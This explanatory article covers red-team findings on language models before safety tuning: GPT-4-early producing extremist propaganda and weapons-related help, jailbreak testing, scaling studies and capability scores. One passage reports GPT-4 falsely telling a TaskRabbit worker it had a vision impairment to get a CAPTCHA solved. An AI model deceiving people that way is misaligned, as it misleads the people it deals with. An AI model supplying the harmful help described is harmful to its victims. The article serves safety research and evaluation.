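# Harmful Assistance from Language Models Before Safety Tuning, and How It Grows with General Capability

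## What a model is before safety tuning

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. This gives it general abilities, some of which would also help a person break into a computer network, run a fraud, spread propaganda or make a weapon. Developers therefore add safety tuning, which trains the model to decline or redirect harmful requests. Without it, a model will often comply with them. Researchers study models that haven't had safety tuning to find out how much harm their help could do, and whether that harm grows as models become more capable in general.

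### From text prediction to an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might follow. The training software then adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. The text comes from many sources. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document that the AI company Anthropic published with the models' September release, lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated.

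Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. If someone types in a question about a dripping tap, the model may answer it or may produce four more questions about taps, since web pages with one such question often contain others. Plain text prediction rewards neither refusing nor being useful. This makes base models awkward to test, because a poor answer may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, or only that the prompt did not look like the start of a document containing it.

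Instruction tuning deals with the second problem by training the model to do what a user asks. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of the method at Anthropic. Paid workers held open-ended conversations with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. The researchers trained a second model, the preference model, to predict these choices. They then used reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error with scores, to train the assistant to give responses that the preference model rated highly.

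Safety tuning used the same method with different conversations. The workers did red teaming, which means they tried to provoke harmful output such as toxic language or help planning a bank robbery. They picked the more harmful of the two responses, which showed the researchers what to train the model to avoid.

Because Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately, they could train one assistant on helpfulness alone and another on both. The helpfulness-only assistant was far easier to red-team, which may be explained by a result from their preference models. A preference model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. A model with no information about harm would be right about half the time, so one that does much worse systematically ranks the wrong response higher, presumably because a full and friendly answer to a harmful request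 scores well when only helpfulness counts. Instruction tuning therefore trains the model to comply with requests, including harmful ones. Some real systems have had this training without harmlessness training. Bai and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's InstructGPT, an instruction-tuned relative of GPT-3.

The same experiments offer some evidence on whether tuning changes a model's abilities or only its behavior. The researchers gave models ordinary language tests before and after the combined training. The larger models (13 and 52 billion parameters) did better after tuning when the prompt had no worked examples, and about the same when it had a few. One would expect this if the models mostly had the ability already and tuning made it easier to draw out. Small models got worse after tuning, though, so the result depends on size, and these 2022 models were all much smaller than current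 ones.

### Base, helpful-only and released models

A helpful-only model, which some developers call "railfree" or "pre-mitigation", is a version between a base model and a commercial product. It follows instructions but has little or no training to refuse. Developers use it for testing, and most people never encounter it. In 2022, OpenAI's red teams worked with an early GPT-4 that was close to a helpful-only model.

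Refusal training builds safeguards into a released model's weights, while filters, monitoring and access rules add protection from outside the model. Anthropic sells one set of weights under two names: Fable, which anyone can use and which has extra blocks on biology and hacking, and Mythos, which has looser blocks and is for vetted customers. Mythos 5.1 is still safety-tuned, unlike a helpful-only model, even though Anthropic at one point describes it as having "no safeguards". In a test of malicious coding requests, it refused 90.3% of the time without the outer protections that Anthropic adds in production.

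Models often do not pass through a helpful-only state on the way to release, so testers cannot always take a copy of one during training. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one that has no safety measures applied, refuses nothing, and is at least about as capable as the released version on uncontroversial subjects. The paper also notes that developers may train for several goals at once, including refusal, so that no such version ever existed. In that case, the developer has to make a helpful-only model specially.

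More recent practice has blurred the stages further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment work that runs from the composition of the pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that starting the interventions earlier in pretraining left models more likely to comply with harmless requests. If safety work of this kind becomes normal, even a base model will no longer show what a model is like before safety work.

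A helpful-only model's score is an estimate of what the released model could do without its refusals, and it can be wrong, most obviously by being too low. Anthropic ran most of its biology tests on an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use tasks. Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions. It also noted that some weaknesses its testers saw, such as overoptimistic plans and made-up figures, may be worse in the helpful-only version than in the released model.

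### Competence and willingness

The share of harmful requests that a model gives useful help with is the product of two quantities, willingness and competence. Willingness is how often the model tries to fulfill a harmful request. The term refers only to this frequency and implies nothing about what the model wants. Competence is how often those attempts are good enough to be useful.

Two hypothetical models receive the same set of harmful requests. Neither has had safety tuning, and each complies with 90% of the requests. When they comply, the weaker Model A gives a useful answer 10% of the time, and the stronger Model B does so 60% of the time. Model B's developer then gives it safety tuning.

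| | Complies | Useful when it complies | Gives useful help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Model B | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Model B after safety tuning | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |

Model B gives six times as much useful help as Model A, entirely because it is more competent. Safety tuning then cuts B's useful help by a factor of 45, entirely by reducing its willingness to help. Judging by the last column alone, the tuned Model B is safer than Model A, and that is correct as long as its refusals hold. If they fail completely, B's figure returns to 54%, while A's never exceeds 9% even without refusals.

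The 60% in the bottom row is an assumption, and it is hard to check in practice because the few requests that a tuned model still answers are not a random sample. They may be the vaguer or milder ones, so a tester who graded only those answers could get a figure far from 60%. A refusal-corrected score has the same problem, since it measures accuracy only on the questions a model agreed to answer. To learn whether competence is unchanged, a tester also needs answers to the other 98% of requests, which requires a version of the model that will give them.

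Published measures differ in how much they reflect a model's willingness to help with harmful requests and how much they reflect its ability. OpenAI reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which a model's responses and actions stay within company policy, which mostly measures willingness. In its tests against persistent attackers, OpenAI scores responses by whether they could meaningfully assist with the harmful request, so a model can score well because it lacks the ability to help. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* separates willingness from ability most clearly, using an automated grader that sorts responses into "compliant and helpful", "compliant but unhelpful", partial refusal and full refusal. The paper applies this scheme to harmless requests, to catch models that refuse too much, but harmful requests need the same distinction between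 helpful and unhelpful compliance.

A model's harmful capability before safety tuning can increase even when the released version's behavior doesn't change. Anthropic put helpful-only versions of its models into a simulated social media environment and told them to run a deceptive political campaign lasting several weeks. Graders scored each campaign out of 32. At the hardest setting, Claude Mythos 5 had median scores of 24.0 and 23.5 in the two scenarios, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, had 29.5 and 28.5. The fully trained versions of both models refused the task, so testing only the released models would have shown no change. Anthropic treats the result with caution because the scores were close to the ceiling and the campaign's targets were simulated people.

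### Why the same skill serves good and bad ends

Developers mostly cannot leave harmful abilities out of a model, because those abilities are not separate from the useful ones. A model that can write a clear, courteous letter in the style of a bank can do so for the bank or for someone pretending to be the bank. A model finds a bug by tracing what a program does with an unexpected input and detecting that nothing checks for it. That finding can help a maintainer repair the program or an intruder break into it. A model can help a student whose yeast culture will not grow by listing likely causes in a sensible order (temperature, contamination, old stock) and explaining how to rule them out one at a time. The same reasoning applies with little change to other cultures, including harmful ones.

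Hacking offers the best evidence that this is more than an analogy. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 essay by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that automated systems in a US government contest found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. Attackers would have wanted the same list of vulnerabilities. The essay adds that a model can be dangerous without being misaligned, that is, without departing from what its developers and users intended. A model that obediently carries out a malicious request, for example, is doing what its user intended.

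Harmful and permitted requests call for much the same skill, so safety tuning has to teach the model to sort them by purpose and likely effect. Anthropic tests this with 61 malicious coding requests, such as writing malware, and 61 that are sensitive but permitted, such as checking a website for weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the first group and succeeded with 98.4% of the second, which shows that it kept the skill after tuning.

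Harmful abilities may not all be general. Some harmful tasks depend on particular facts that appear in few documents and have few innocent uses, and leaving those documents out of the training data might keep a model from helping with them. What share of harmful tasks are like this is an empirical question.

### Why developers test without refusals

It is worth testing a model before safety tuning even if the public only uses the tuned version, because refusals can change while the model's capabilities remain.

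A model's safeguards can fail. Bowen and colleagues observe that testers cannot identify every way past them, so a test of the released version gives only a lower bound on the harm an adversary could do with it. Thieves or insiders may also obtain the weights, and could then run the model without the product's filters and monitoring.

Developers also relax safeguards on purpose. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes programmes through which organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version. OpenAI similarly blocked advanced abilities such as exploit creation when it launched GPT-6 Astra, and planned to give trusted users access later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* (September 2026). Assessing such releases requires knowing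 what the models will do with fewer safeguards.

The untuned model matters even more for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The developer's filters don't apply to downloaded copies, other people can undo the refusal training, and no one can recall the files. A developer who publishes the weights is therefore in effect releasing the untuned model.

Another reason is that refusals distort measurements. Anthropic used a helpful-only version for much of its biology testing because the finished model's refusals would have lowered its scores. It would then have been impossible to tell whether a low score reflected inability or refusal.

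Bowen and colleagues want companies to report test results both with and without refusals, because release decisions should depend on both. They found that companies rarely do this. A model that seldom refuses may be safe to release today if it has no dangerous abilities, but a more capable successor that refuses as seldom may not be. A model with dangerous abilities that refuses reliably may be fit for a monitored service but quite unfit for download.

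### What the evidence has to settle

The invented example supplied the 60% figure. The corresponding figure for real models can't be looked up, and most of the disagreement is about how it changes.

The harmful help a model can give before safety tuning may closely follow its general capability, meaning how well it does across many ordinary tasks. Researchers often summarise general capability in one composite score. If the two rise together, making a model more useful also makes it more capable of helping with harm. CSIS gives a reason to doubt that this increase is even across fields. Models train heavily on code and can work directly on computer networks, whereas work in biology requires materials and laboratories, and propaganda requires an audience. A close link would also let researchers forecast what harmful help a model could give before anyone builds it, and people can check whether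 such forecasts come true.

How developers can limit a model's ability to help with harmful tasks depends on where that ability comes from. If it comes from a limited set of documents, they can act early, for example by leaving those documents out of the training data, but if it comes from general skill at reading, coding and reasoning, they have to rely on refusals and access rules.

Even a useful answer may not lead to harm. CSIS compares the resources a person brings to a task, such as training, money and equipment, to a ladder with some rungs already in place, and asks which missing rungs a model supplies. Uplift is the usual term for how much better people do with a model than with ordinary resources such as a search engine. A model with a high test score may provide large uplift or almost none, so measuring uplift requires trials with people.

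Finally, any of these measurements may be wrong. A low score can mean that the model can't do the task, that it still refused some requests, or that the testers did too little to draw out its best performance, which is called elicitation. A high score can come from a test that is easier than the real task.

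## What red teams recorded

Much of the early evidence about models without safety tuning comes from case records, in which someone asked a model for something harmful and published a description of its response. The main records date from 2019 to 2023. Newer models no longer have many of the limits described in these records, so the records are best read as history.

### Extremist text from GPT-2 and GPT-3

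When OpenAI announced the base model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released them one at a time over the next nine months while asking outside groups to study the risks. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports the results.

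One of these groups was the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) at the Middlebury Institute. Its researchers collected four sets of extremist writing (right-wing, Islamist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist) and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each. They then gave every copy the same opening words, about the greatest danger facing the world, and generated roughly 50 outputs from each.

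Ideology is hard to score, so the researchers measured it indirectly. They checked which words were distinctive to each copy's output and whether topic-sorting software could separate the four ideologies. The software mostly separated them, although one sorting method found no obvious right-wing topic. The outputs used their sources' vocabulary and roughly argued their sources' positions, with some lapses. In one, the right-wing copy produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because a manifesto in its training data presents such arguments to rebut them.

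OpenAI also monitored public forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. It found some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no visible attempts, and the people discussing it showed little technical understanding. OpenAI acknowledged that governments and skilled criminals are much harder to monitor.

In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) repeated CTEC's work with GPT-3. With GPT-2, they had needed 10 to 12 hours of training on a modest rented computer to get convincing extremist text, and it always sounded like a manifesto. With GPT-3, they only had to paste in a few examples of what they wanted. The model continued forum threads in several voices and wrote manifestos in the style of different movements. It also produced antisemitic comments in Russian from English descriptions, though with more grammatical mistakes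 than in English.

GPT-3 gave neutral and mostly correct answers to plain questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory. When the prompt included three sample answers written from a believer's point of view, it answered the same questions the way a believer would, which is what one would expect from a base model.

McGuffie and Newhouse took their examples from the first or second attempt at each prompt to avoid cherry-picking, so their paper is fairly good evidence that such text was easy to get. It is much weaker evidence that the text would radicalise anyone, because they didn't test it on readers. They judged this by comparing the outputs with four features from research on radicalisation, such as whether a text builds a strong group identity, and called for a survey to find out whether people would believe the text.

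### How OpenAI tested GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, began recruiting outside experts to test it that month, and released it in March 2023. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risk, cybersecurity, disinformation, law and healthcare. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team*, an article in the *Financial Times*. Each had spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and most received about $100 an hour.

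OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published when the model was released, compares two versions of it. GPT-4-early had instruction tuning and, in OpenAI's words, "minimal safety mitigations". GPT-4-launch had further training for helpfulness and harmlessness and was the version released to the public. OpenAI left out the base model because the experts testing it found it hard to bring out the behavior they were looking for, so the card doesn't show what pretraining alone produces.

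GPT-4-early wasn't quite a helpful-only model either. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, Labenz remembered an early version as "totally amoral" and willing to do anything a user asked. But OpenAI writes that GPT-4-early tended to refuse some innocuous requests, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows an early version declining to say where to find cheap cigarettes. The accounts may describe different versions, since OpenAI gave its testers several over the six months.

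Most of the testing was qualitative. Experts probed the model by hand in their own fields, OpenAI changed the model in response, and the experts tried again. OpenAI also built automated tests to compare versions of the model during training. It wrote prompts meant to draw out hate speech and advice on self-harm and crime, then used software classifiers and human reviewers to count how often the responses contained such material. The card shows many of the experts' examples in pairs, with responses from GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch to the same prompt.

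### Attacks and weapons

Several of the displayed prompts ask for help killing many people cheaply, making a dangerous chemical at home, buying an unlicensed gun, or laundering money. GPT-4-early answered all of these prompts, but GPT-4-launch refused them.

Red teamers tested whether GPT-4 could supply information that someone trying to acquire nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons would need. They put a set of questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that the research went faster with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, without any loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that a key risk was the model's ability to produce public but obscure information in a form that a non-expert could understand. It thought this would be most useful to people without formal scientific training.

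This comparison is the closest thing in the card to a measurement of uplift, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI doesn't give the number of questions or testers, or any of the times. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that there was no rigorous testing of GPT-4's speed against other methods. The saving of several hours may well be right for the cases where it happened, but how typical those cases were is unknown.

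The testers also got the model to suggest vulnerable targets, rework some harmful biochemical compounds that were already public, and identify mutations that can change how dangerous a pathogen is. They thought its feedback on a user's plans for obtaining materials could help an attacker. The model also produced useful information about equipment and suppliers, including companies more likely to break US export rules.

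The red teams also recorded many failures. Many answers were too vague to use, proposed something impractical, or contained errors that could have delayed or wrecked an attacker's project. Longer answers had more errors. Answers were especially likely to be vague or wrong when the request was for multi-step instructions for making a radiological device or a biochemical compound. The wrong answers often looked persuasive. This complicates OpenAI's conclusion about who benefits, because people without scientific training are also the least able to notice such mistakes.

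According to OpenAI, the red teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. But Andrew White, a chemical engineering professor at the University of Rochester, told Murgia for her article that he had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent, after connecting the model to outside sources that included scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The two accounts may be compatible, because OpenAI's statement may cover only the model working alone, or suggesting a compound may fall short of engineering one. Murgia does not report that anyone made the compound.

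OpenAI's GPT-4 system card includes a chemistry test with added tools, but the published example starts from a leukemia drug. The tester used GPT-4 to find similar chemicals that were on sale, then ordered one. The supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier knew of the tester's university post or had made a mistake.

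Even with a correct answer, an attacker still has most of the work to do. OpenAI notes that information is only one of the things a weapons programme needs, and that the materials and equipment are often hard to get. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks told Gaulkin that the model did not really seem to have given the scientific steps between acquiring material and having something to distribute. John Burden, an AI evaluation researcher at Cambridge, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for a would-be attacker, though he worried about the time a model could save.

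### Hacking and phishing

GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in a program if the code fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It performed poorly at building exploits, the programs that turn a weakness into a break-in. It was no better than existing tools at scouting a target or moving through a network, and worse at finding new weaknesses. Later models overcame these limits, and by 2026 OpenAI had to block exploit creation in GPT-6 Astra.

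GPT-4 was more useful for deceiving people. One red teamer used it in a typical phishing exercise to draft targeted emails to a company's employees. It wrote realistic messages when the tester supplied background about the target, but struggled without that help because it was bad at listing suitable targets and at working recent information into a message. OpenAI's experts concluded that it was not a ready-made improvement on fraudsters' existing methods.

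### Abuse and propaganda

Writing abusive text takes little factual knowledge and no laboratory work, so the weaknesses that undermined the weapons answers mattered less. GPT-4-early wrote a letter threatening sexual violence, jokes about a disabled Muslim man, and advice on hiding self-harm. It also suggested ways to reword an antisemitic statement so that Twitter would not remove it.

GPT-4-launch refused the letter and the self-harm request, and offered to help with friendlier jokes. But it answered the antisemitic prompt with a sentence expressing dislike of Jews in more formal language, and it still wrote a program to score people's attractiveness by race and gender, with a warning attached. OpenAI included these examples partly to show that its mitigations had limits.

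The card shows GPT-4-early writing propaganda: a recruitment comment for al-Qaeda, social media biographies for a white nationalist, and posts meant to frighten women in San Francisco away from abortion clinics. GPT-4-launch refused all three requests. Red teamers also got plausible suggestions for setting two factions of a group against each other, and realistic messages tailored to a person whose details they had supplied. Early results suggested that the model could write in favor of autocratic governments in several languages, and that it could respond to quite subtle hints about what the user wanted.

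In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI concluded that the model "can rival human propagandists in many domains", especially with a human editor. This is probably the card's strongest claim about harmful ability, and it rests on the testers' judgment. OpenAI doesn't describe comparing GPT-4 with human writers or testing its output on readers. It expected GPT-4 to do better than GPT-3, which researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and elsewhere had already found useful for propaganda. It also noted that GPT-4's tendency to make things up would make it less useful to propagandists where reliability matters.

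### What the mitigations changed

OpenAI reports that after its safety work, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. It also followed company policy 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. On a standard set of web snippets used to test for toxic language, GPT-4 produced toxic output 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

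These figures compare two different models, and GPT-3.5 had already been tuned. Isolating the effect of the mitigations would require the same figures for GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch, which OpenAI did not publish. The 82% is also a relative reduction, so if GPT-3.5 had given disallowed content in half of the cases, GPT-4 would have done so in 9%. None of these figures show how often GPT-4-early, the model before safety tuning, complied.

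The displayed pairs compare the right versions, but only on prompts that OpenAI chose. OpenAI also used prompts written by its red teamers as training data. Paul Röttger, who tested the model for hate speech and extremism, told the news site Sifted that when he reported a harmful response, OpenAI would deal with the problem, and the model would refuse the same prompt when he tried it later. A refusal in one of the displayed pairs is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4-launch would respond to a request that nobody had reported.

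OpenAI wrote that people could still get harmful content from GPT-4-launch and that the pretrained model's fundamental capabilities "remain latent" after tuning.

### What a selected example can prove

OpenAI warned that its examples were "cherry picked" and not zero-shot. Zero-shot usually means that a prompt contains no worked examples, but OpenAI seems to use "not zero-shot" more loosely here to mean that the testers needed several tries to get these outputs.

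A single example proves that a model can do something, but not how often it will comply or how often it will do the task well. GPT-4-early wrote a threatening letter good enough to impress somebody, but a reader can't tell whether the tester got it on the first attempt or the fiftieth, and a model that complies once in fifty attempts is very different from one that always complies.

Comparing models by their best outputs can hide differences between them, as happened in research on GPT-2. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain first showed people the news stories they had judged most readable from each batch. Readers found the stories from the two largest versions about as credible as real *New York Times* articles. Kreps and McCain then repeated the study with 300 stories per version, cleaned up only by software, and 200 readers per version. On a ten-point scale, average credibility was 6.07 for the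 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million one and 6.91 for the largest. Many readers now complained that they couldn't follow the logic, and one objected that a story had the United States and North Korea fighting two nuclear wars. Solaiman and colleagues noted that the earlier selection had masked some of the differences between versions.

A red team's failure to get a harmful result from a model proves less than a success, because the model might succeed with further training or added tools. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself to new computers without human help, and found it ineffective. But ARC could not train the model for the task and did not have the final version, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. OpenAI accepted that a reliable judgment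 would need more experiments. White's nerve agent is further evidence, if his account and OpenAI's are both accurate, because adding tools produced a result that testers had not got from the model alone.

In the card's best-known example, also from ARC's work, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to get help solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC found the model far less capable of acting on its own than that exchange alone suggests.

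OpenAI printed plenty of offensive text but very little about weapons, so the most dangerous findings are the hardest to check. According to Gaulkin, Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher credited with the weapons part of the work, said the goal was to inform good-faith readers without informing bad actors. That goal is hard to object to, but it means outsiders have to take the weapons findings largely on trust, whereas they can judge the white nationalist biographies for themselves.

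A tester's overall impression is also a poor substitute for a score. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations spent about 10 hours on GPT-4, largely with what Gaulkin calls the "non-safety" version. She told him, "I didn't think it was that scary." Two weeks later Murgia quoted her as saying she had not expected "quite such a detailed how-to" on cyberattacks against military systems. Kahn may have meant both, since an answer can be detailed and still add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere. But a reader judging how dangerous GPT-4 was could take either remark as the finding.

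CTEC's researchers needed hours of extra training to get what they wanted from GPT-2 and a few pasted examples to get it from GPT-3, while GPT-4's testers often just asked. Greater capability explains some of this difference, but GPT-4-early had also been tuned to follow instructions, and the earlier two models had not. The testers, the requests and the standards of success differed too. Separating these causes requires giving the same task to models of different sizes and with different tuning, as Anthropic did in its 2022 red-team experiment.

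Later system cards moved from displayed examples towards scored tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (September 2023), which covers the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, includes both examples and a refusal rate of 97.2% for requests for illicit advice. By 2026 such percentages were routine, and developers were also scoring how well helpful-only versions of their models performed harmful tasks.

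## Comparing models of different size and capability

Some researchers have given the same test to several sizes of one developer's model to separate the effect of capability from that of tuning. Others have collected scores for dozens of models from many developers and checked whether dangerous knowledge increases with capability.

### Red-teaming three sizes of model

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at Anthropic on models of three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, or weights.

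Each size came in four versions. The plain model was a base model with one sample conversation in its prompt, so that it would reply like an assistant. The prompted model had 14 sample conversations in its prompt, showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. In the rejection-sampling version, the prompted model wrote 16 replies, a preference model ranked them by harmlessness, and the user saw only the top two. The last version was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Bai and colleagues describe.

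The attackers, 324 crowdworkers in the United States, made 38,961 attempts to get something harmful out of a model. The software assigned them to models at random without telling them which one they had. In each attempt, a worker wrote down a plan, held a conversation, usually of one to four turns, and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn. The worker then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers also used the preference model to score every reply for harmlessness and kept the lowest score from each conversation.

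The workers' own ratings of attack success showed no clear trend with model size for any of the four versions. The plain and prompted models were about equally easy to attack. The rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack, apparently because their replies tended to be evasive. The preference model's scores were also flat across sizes for three versions, but improved with size for the RLHF models.

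That improvement is the paper's best-known result, but it is weaker than it looks. RLHF had trained those models to maximise this score, so the larger ones may only have become better at writing replies that score well. The people attacking the models didn't find the larger ones clearly harder to attack successfully.

The flat result for the plain models is more relevant to models before safety tuning, and it appears on both measures. But it mostly reflects how readily a model would say something bad. In a sample of the attacks, the most common topics were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, unethical but non-violent behavior such as lying, and bullying. A small model can write an insult about as well as a large one. When an attack did require expertise, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, the researchers didn't know whether the worker could judge the answer,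 so a confident but useless recipe could have counted as a complete success. They also found no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on Python.

The ratings were noisy too. Three reviewers rescored 1,000 of the conversations, and their agreement with each other and the original attacker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. This noise could hide a small trend, but probably not a large one, since each size of plain model faced more than 1,100 attacks.

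### Toxic text and a questionable skill

The flat trend surprised Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues because earlier work had usually found that larger models produce more toxic text. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports one such result, though its main argument is that developers can predict a model's overall performance much better than its specific abilities.

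In one study, researchers took 1,000 snippets of internet text, half of them toxic, and had language models of different sizes write 25 continuations of each. Software scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. Toxicity rose smoothly with model size after the researchers adjusted for whether the snippet was toxic. DeepMind had reported a very similar trend for its Gopher models.

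A larger base model may simply be better at continuing the tone of a toxic opening. The analysis can't test this, because it estimated one average effect of size across toxic and non-toxic openings. It is also unclear whether readers would notice the difference, and toxicity detectors can be biased regarding some minority groups. The red-team result may differ because a person who can rephrase a request until it works will often succeed with any of the models, which could hide a difference that appears when every model gets the same text.

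The same paper has a clearer example of a questionable skill growing with size. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each person would commit another crime within two years. The prompt included 50 examples with answers. The researchers chose this task because they don't think anyone should use language models for it. Accuracy rose with size and reached 63% for the 52-billion-parameter model, close to the 66% of COMPAS, an algorithm built to make such predictions.

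Racial bias grew as well. Nobody had designed the largest model to predict new crimes. When the description mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted a new crime 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

### Base models that refuse

Many base models refuse harmful requests, even though they have had no safety tuning. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a group of base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for the chat versions. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't simply failing to answer.

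The testers wrote each request as a line of dialogue and left the assistant's reply for the model to fill in. The model predicts what an assistant would probably say, and assistants in its training data sometimes decline. ChatGPT conversations, which are common on recent web pages, do not seem to explain all of these refusals. In a comment under *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of its authors reported that Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public collection of text that predates ChatGPT (the Pile), refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt also described the assistant as helpful and polite, Pythia refused every harmful request, though often incompetently.

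More recent base models vary widely in how often they refuse harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 such requests directly to three of them. A Qwen model refused 97.5%, a LLaMA model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%. A base model's refusal rate therefore depends a good deal on the text its developer trained it on. Anyone who compares a small base model from one company with a large one from another could easily mistake a difference in training text for an effect of size.

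### Turning many tests into one score

A composite capability score is better than size for comparing models from different developers, because developers use different training data and methods. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) built one in *Safetywashing* for 27 base models and 26 chat models, and used it to find out which safety tests merely track general capability.

They started with a table that had a row for each model and a column for each of 12 ordinary tests, covering subjects such as common sense, mathematics and medicine. They standardised every column, which means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a test with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate. They then applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. The weights make up the first principal component, and a model's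 capability score is its own weighted sum:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's standardised score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise making the weights larger could increase the differences between models without limit.

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. If the 12 tests had been unrelated, it would have accounted for only about 8%. Models that do well on one ordinary test therefore tend to do well on the others. Size alone is a misleading measure of capability, since Llama-3 8B scored 1.10 and Falcon 40B, with five times as many parameters, scored 0.54.

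Last, Ren and colleagues compared capability with safety. They scored every safety test so that higher meant safer, then calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares only how the models rank. It is 1 if the models rank in the same order on capability and safety, −1 if the order is exactly reversed, and around 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

An invented example with four models and two ordinary tests shows the whole calculation. The "hazard test" score is 100 minus the percentage of questions about dangerous subjects that the model got right, and "attacks resisted" is the percentage of attempts that failed to get past the model's refusals.

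| Model | Reading | Maths | Capability score | Hazard test (inverted) | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30 | 10 | −1.78 | 70 | 60 |
| Q | 50 | 40 | −0.32 | 55 | 85 |
| R | 70 | 30 | 0.04 | 60 | 40 |
| S | 90 | 80 | 2.06 | 30 | 65 |

The reading scores average 60, with a standard deviation of 22.4. S scored 30 points above that average, so its standardised reading score is 30 ÷ 22.4, or 1.34. Its standardised maths score is 1.57. When there are only two tests and their scores rise together, the first principal component always weights them equally, at 0.707 each, so S's capability score is 0.707 × (1.34 + 1.57), or 2.06.

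From least to most capable, the models rank P, Q, R, S. From least to most safe on the inverted hazard test, they rank S, Q, R, P. The Spearman correlation is calculated from the squared differences between each model's two ranks. P and S each differ by three places and Q and R by none, so the squares add up to 18. For four models, the correlation is then 1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (4 × 15) = −0.8. The same calculation for attacks resisted gives exactly 0. In this example, the more capable models tend to have more dangerous knowledge, but they are neither better nor worse at resisting attacks.

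Principal component analysis in this form requires a score for every model on every benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score from the research group Epoch AI, avoids this requirement by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together. It can therefore put models on one scale even when they were tested on different benchmarks, including old and new models with few benchmarks in common.

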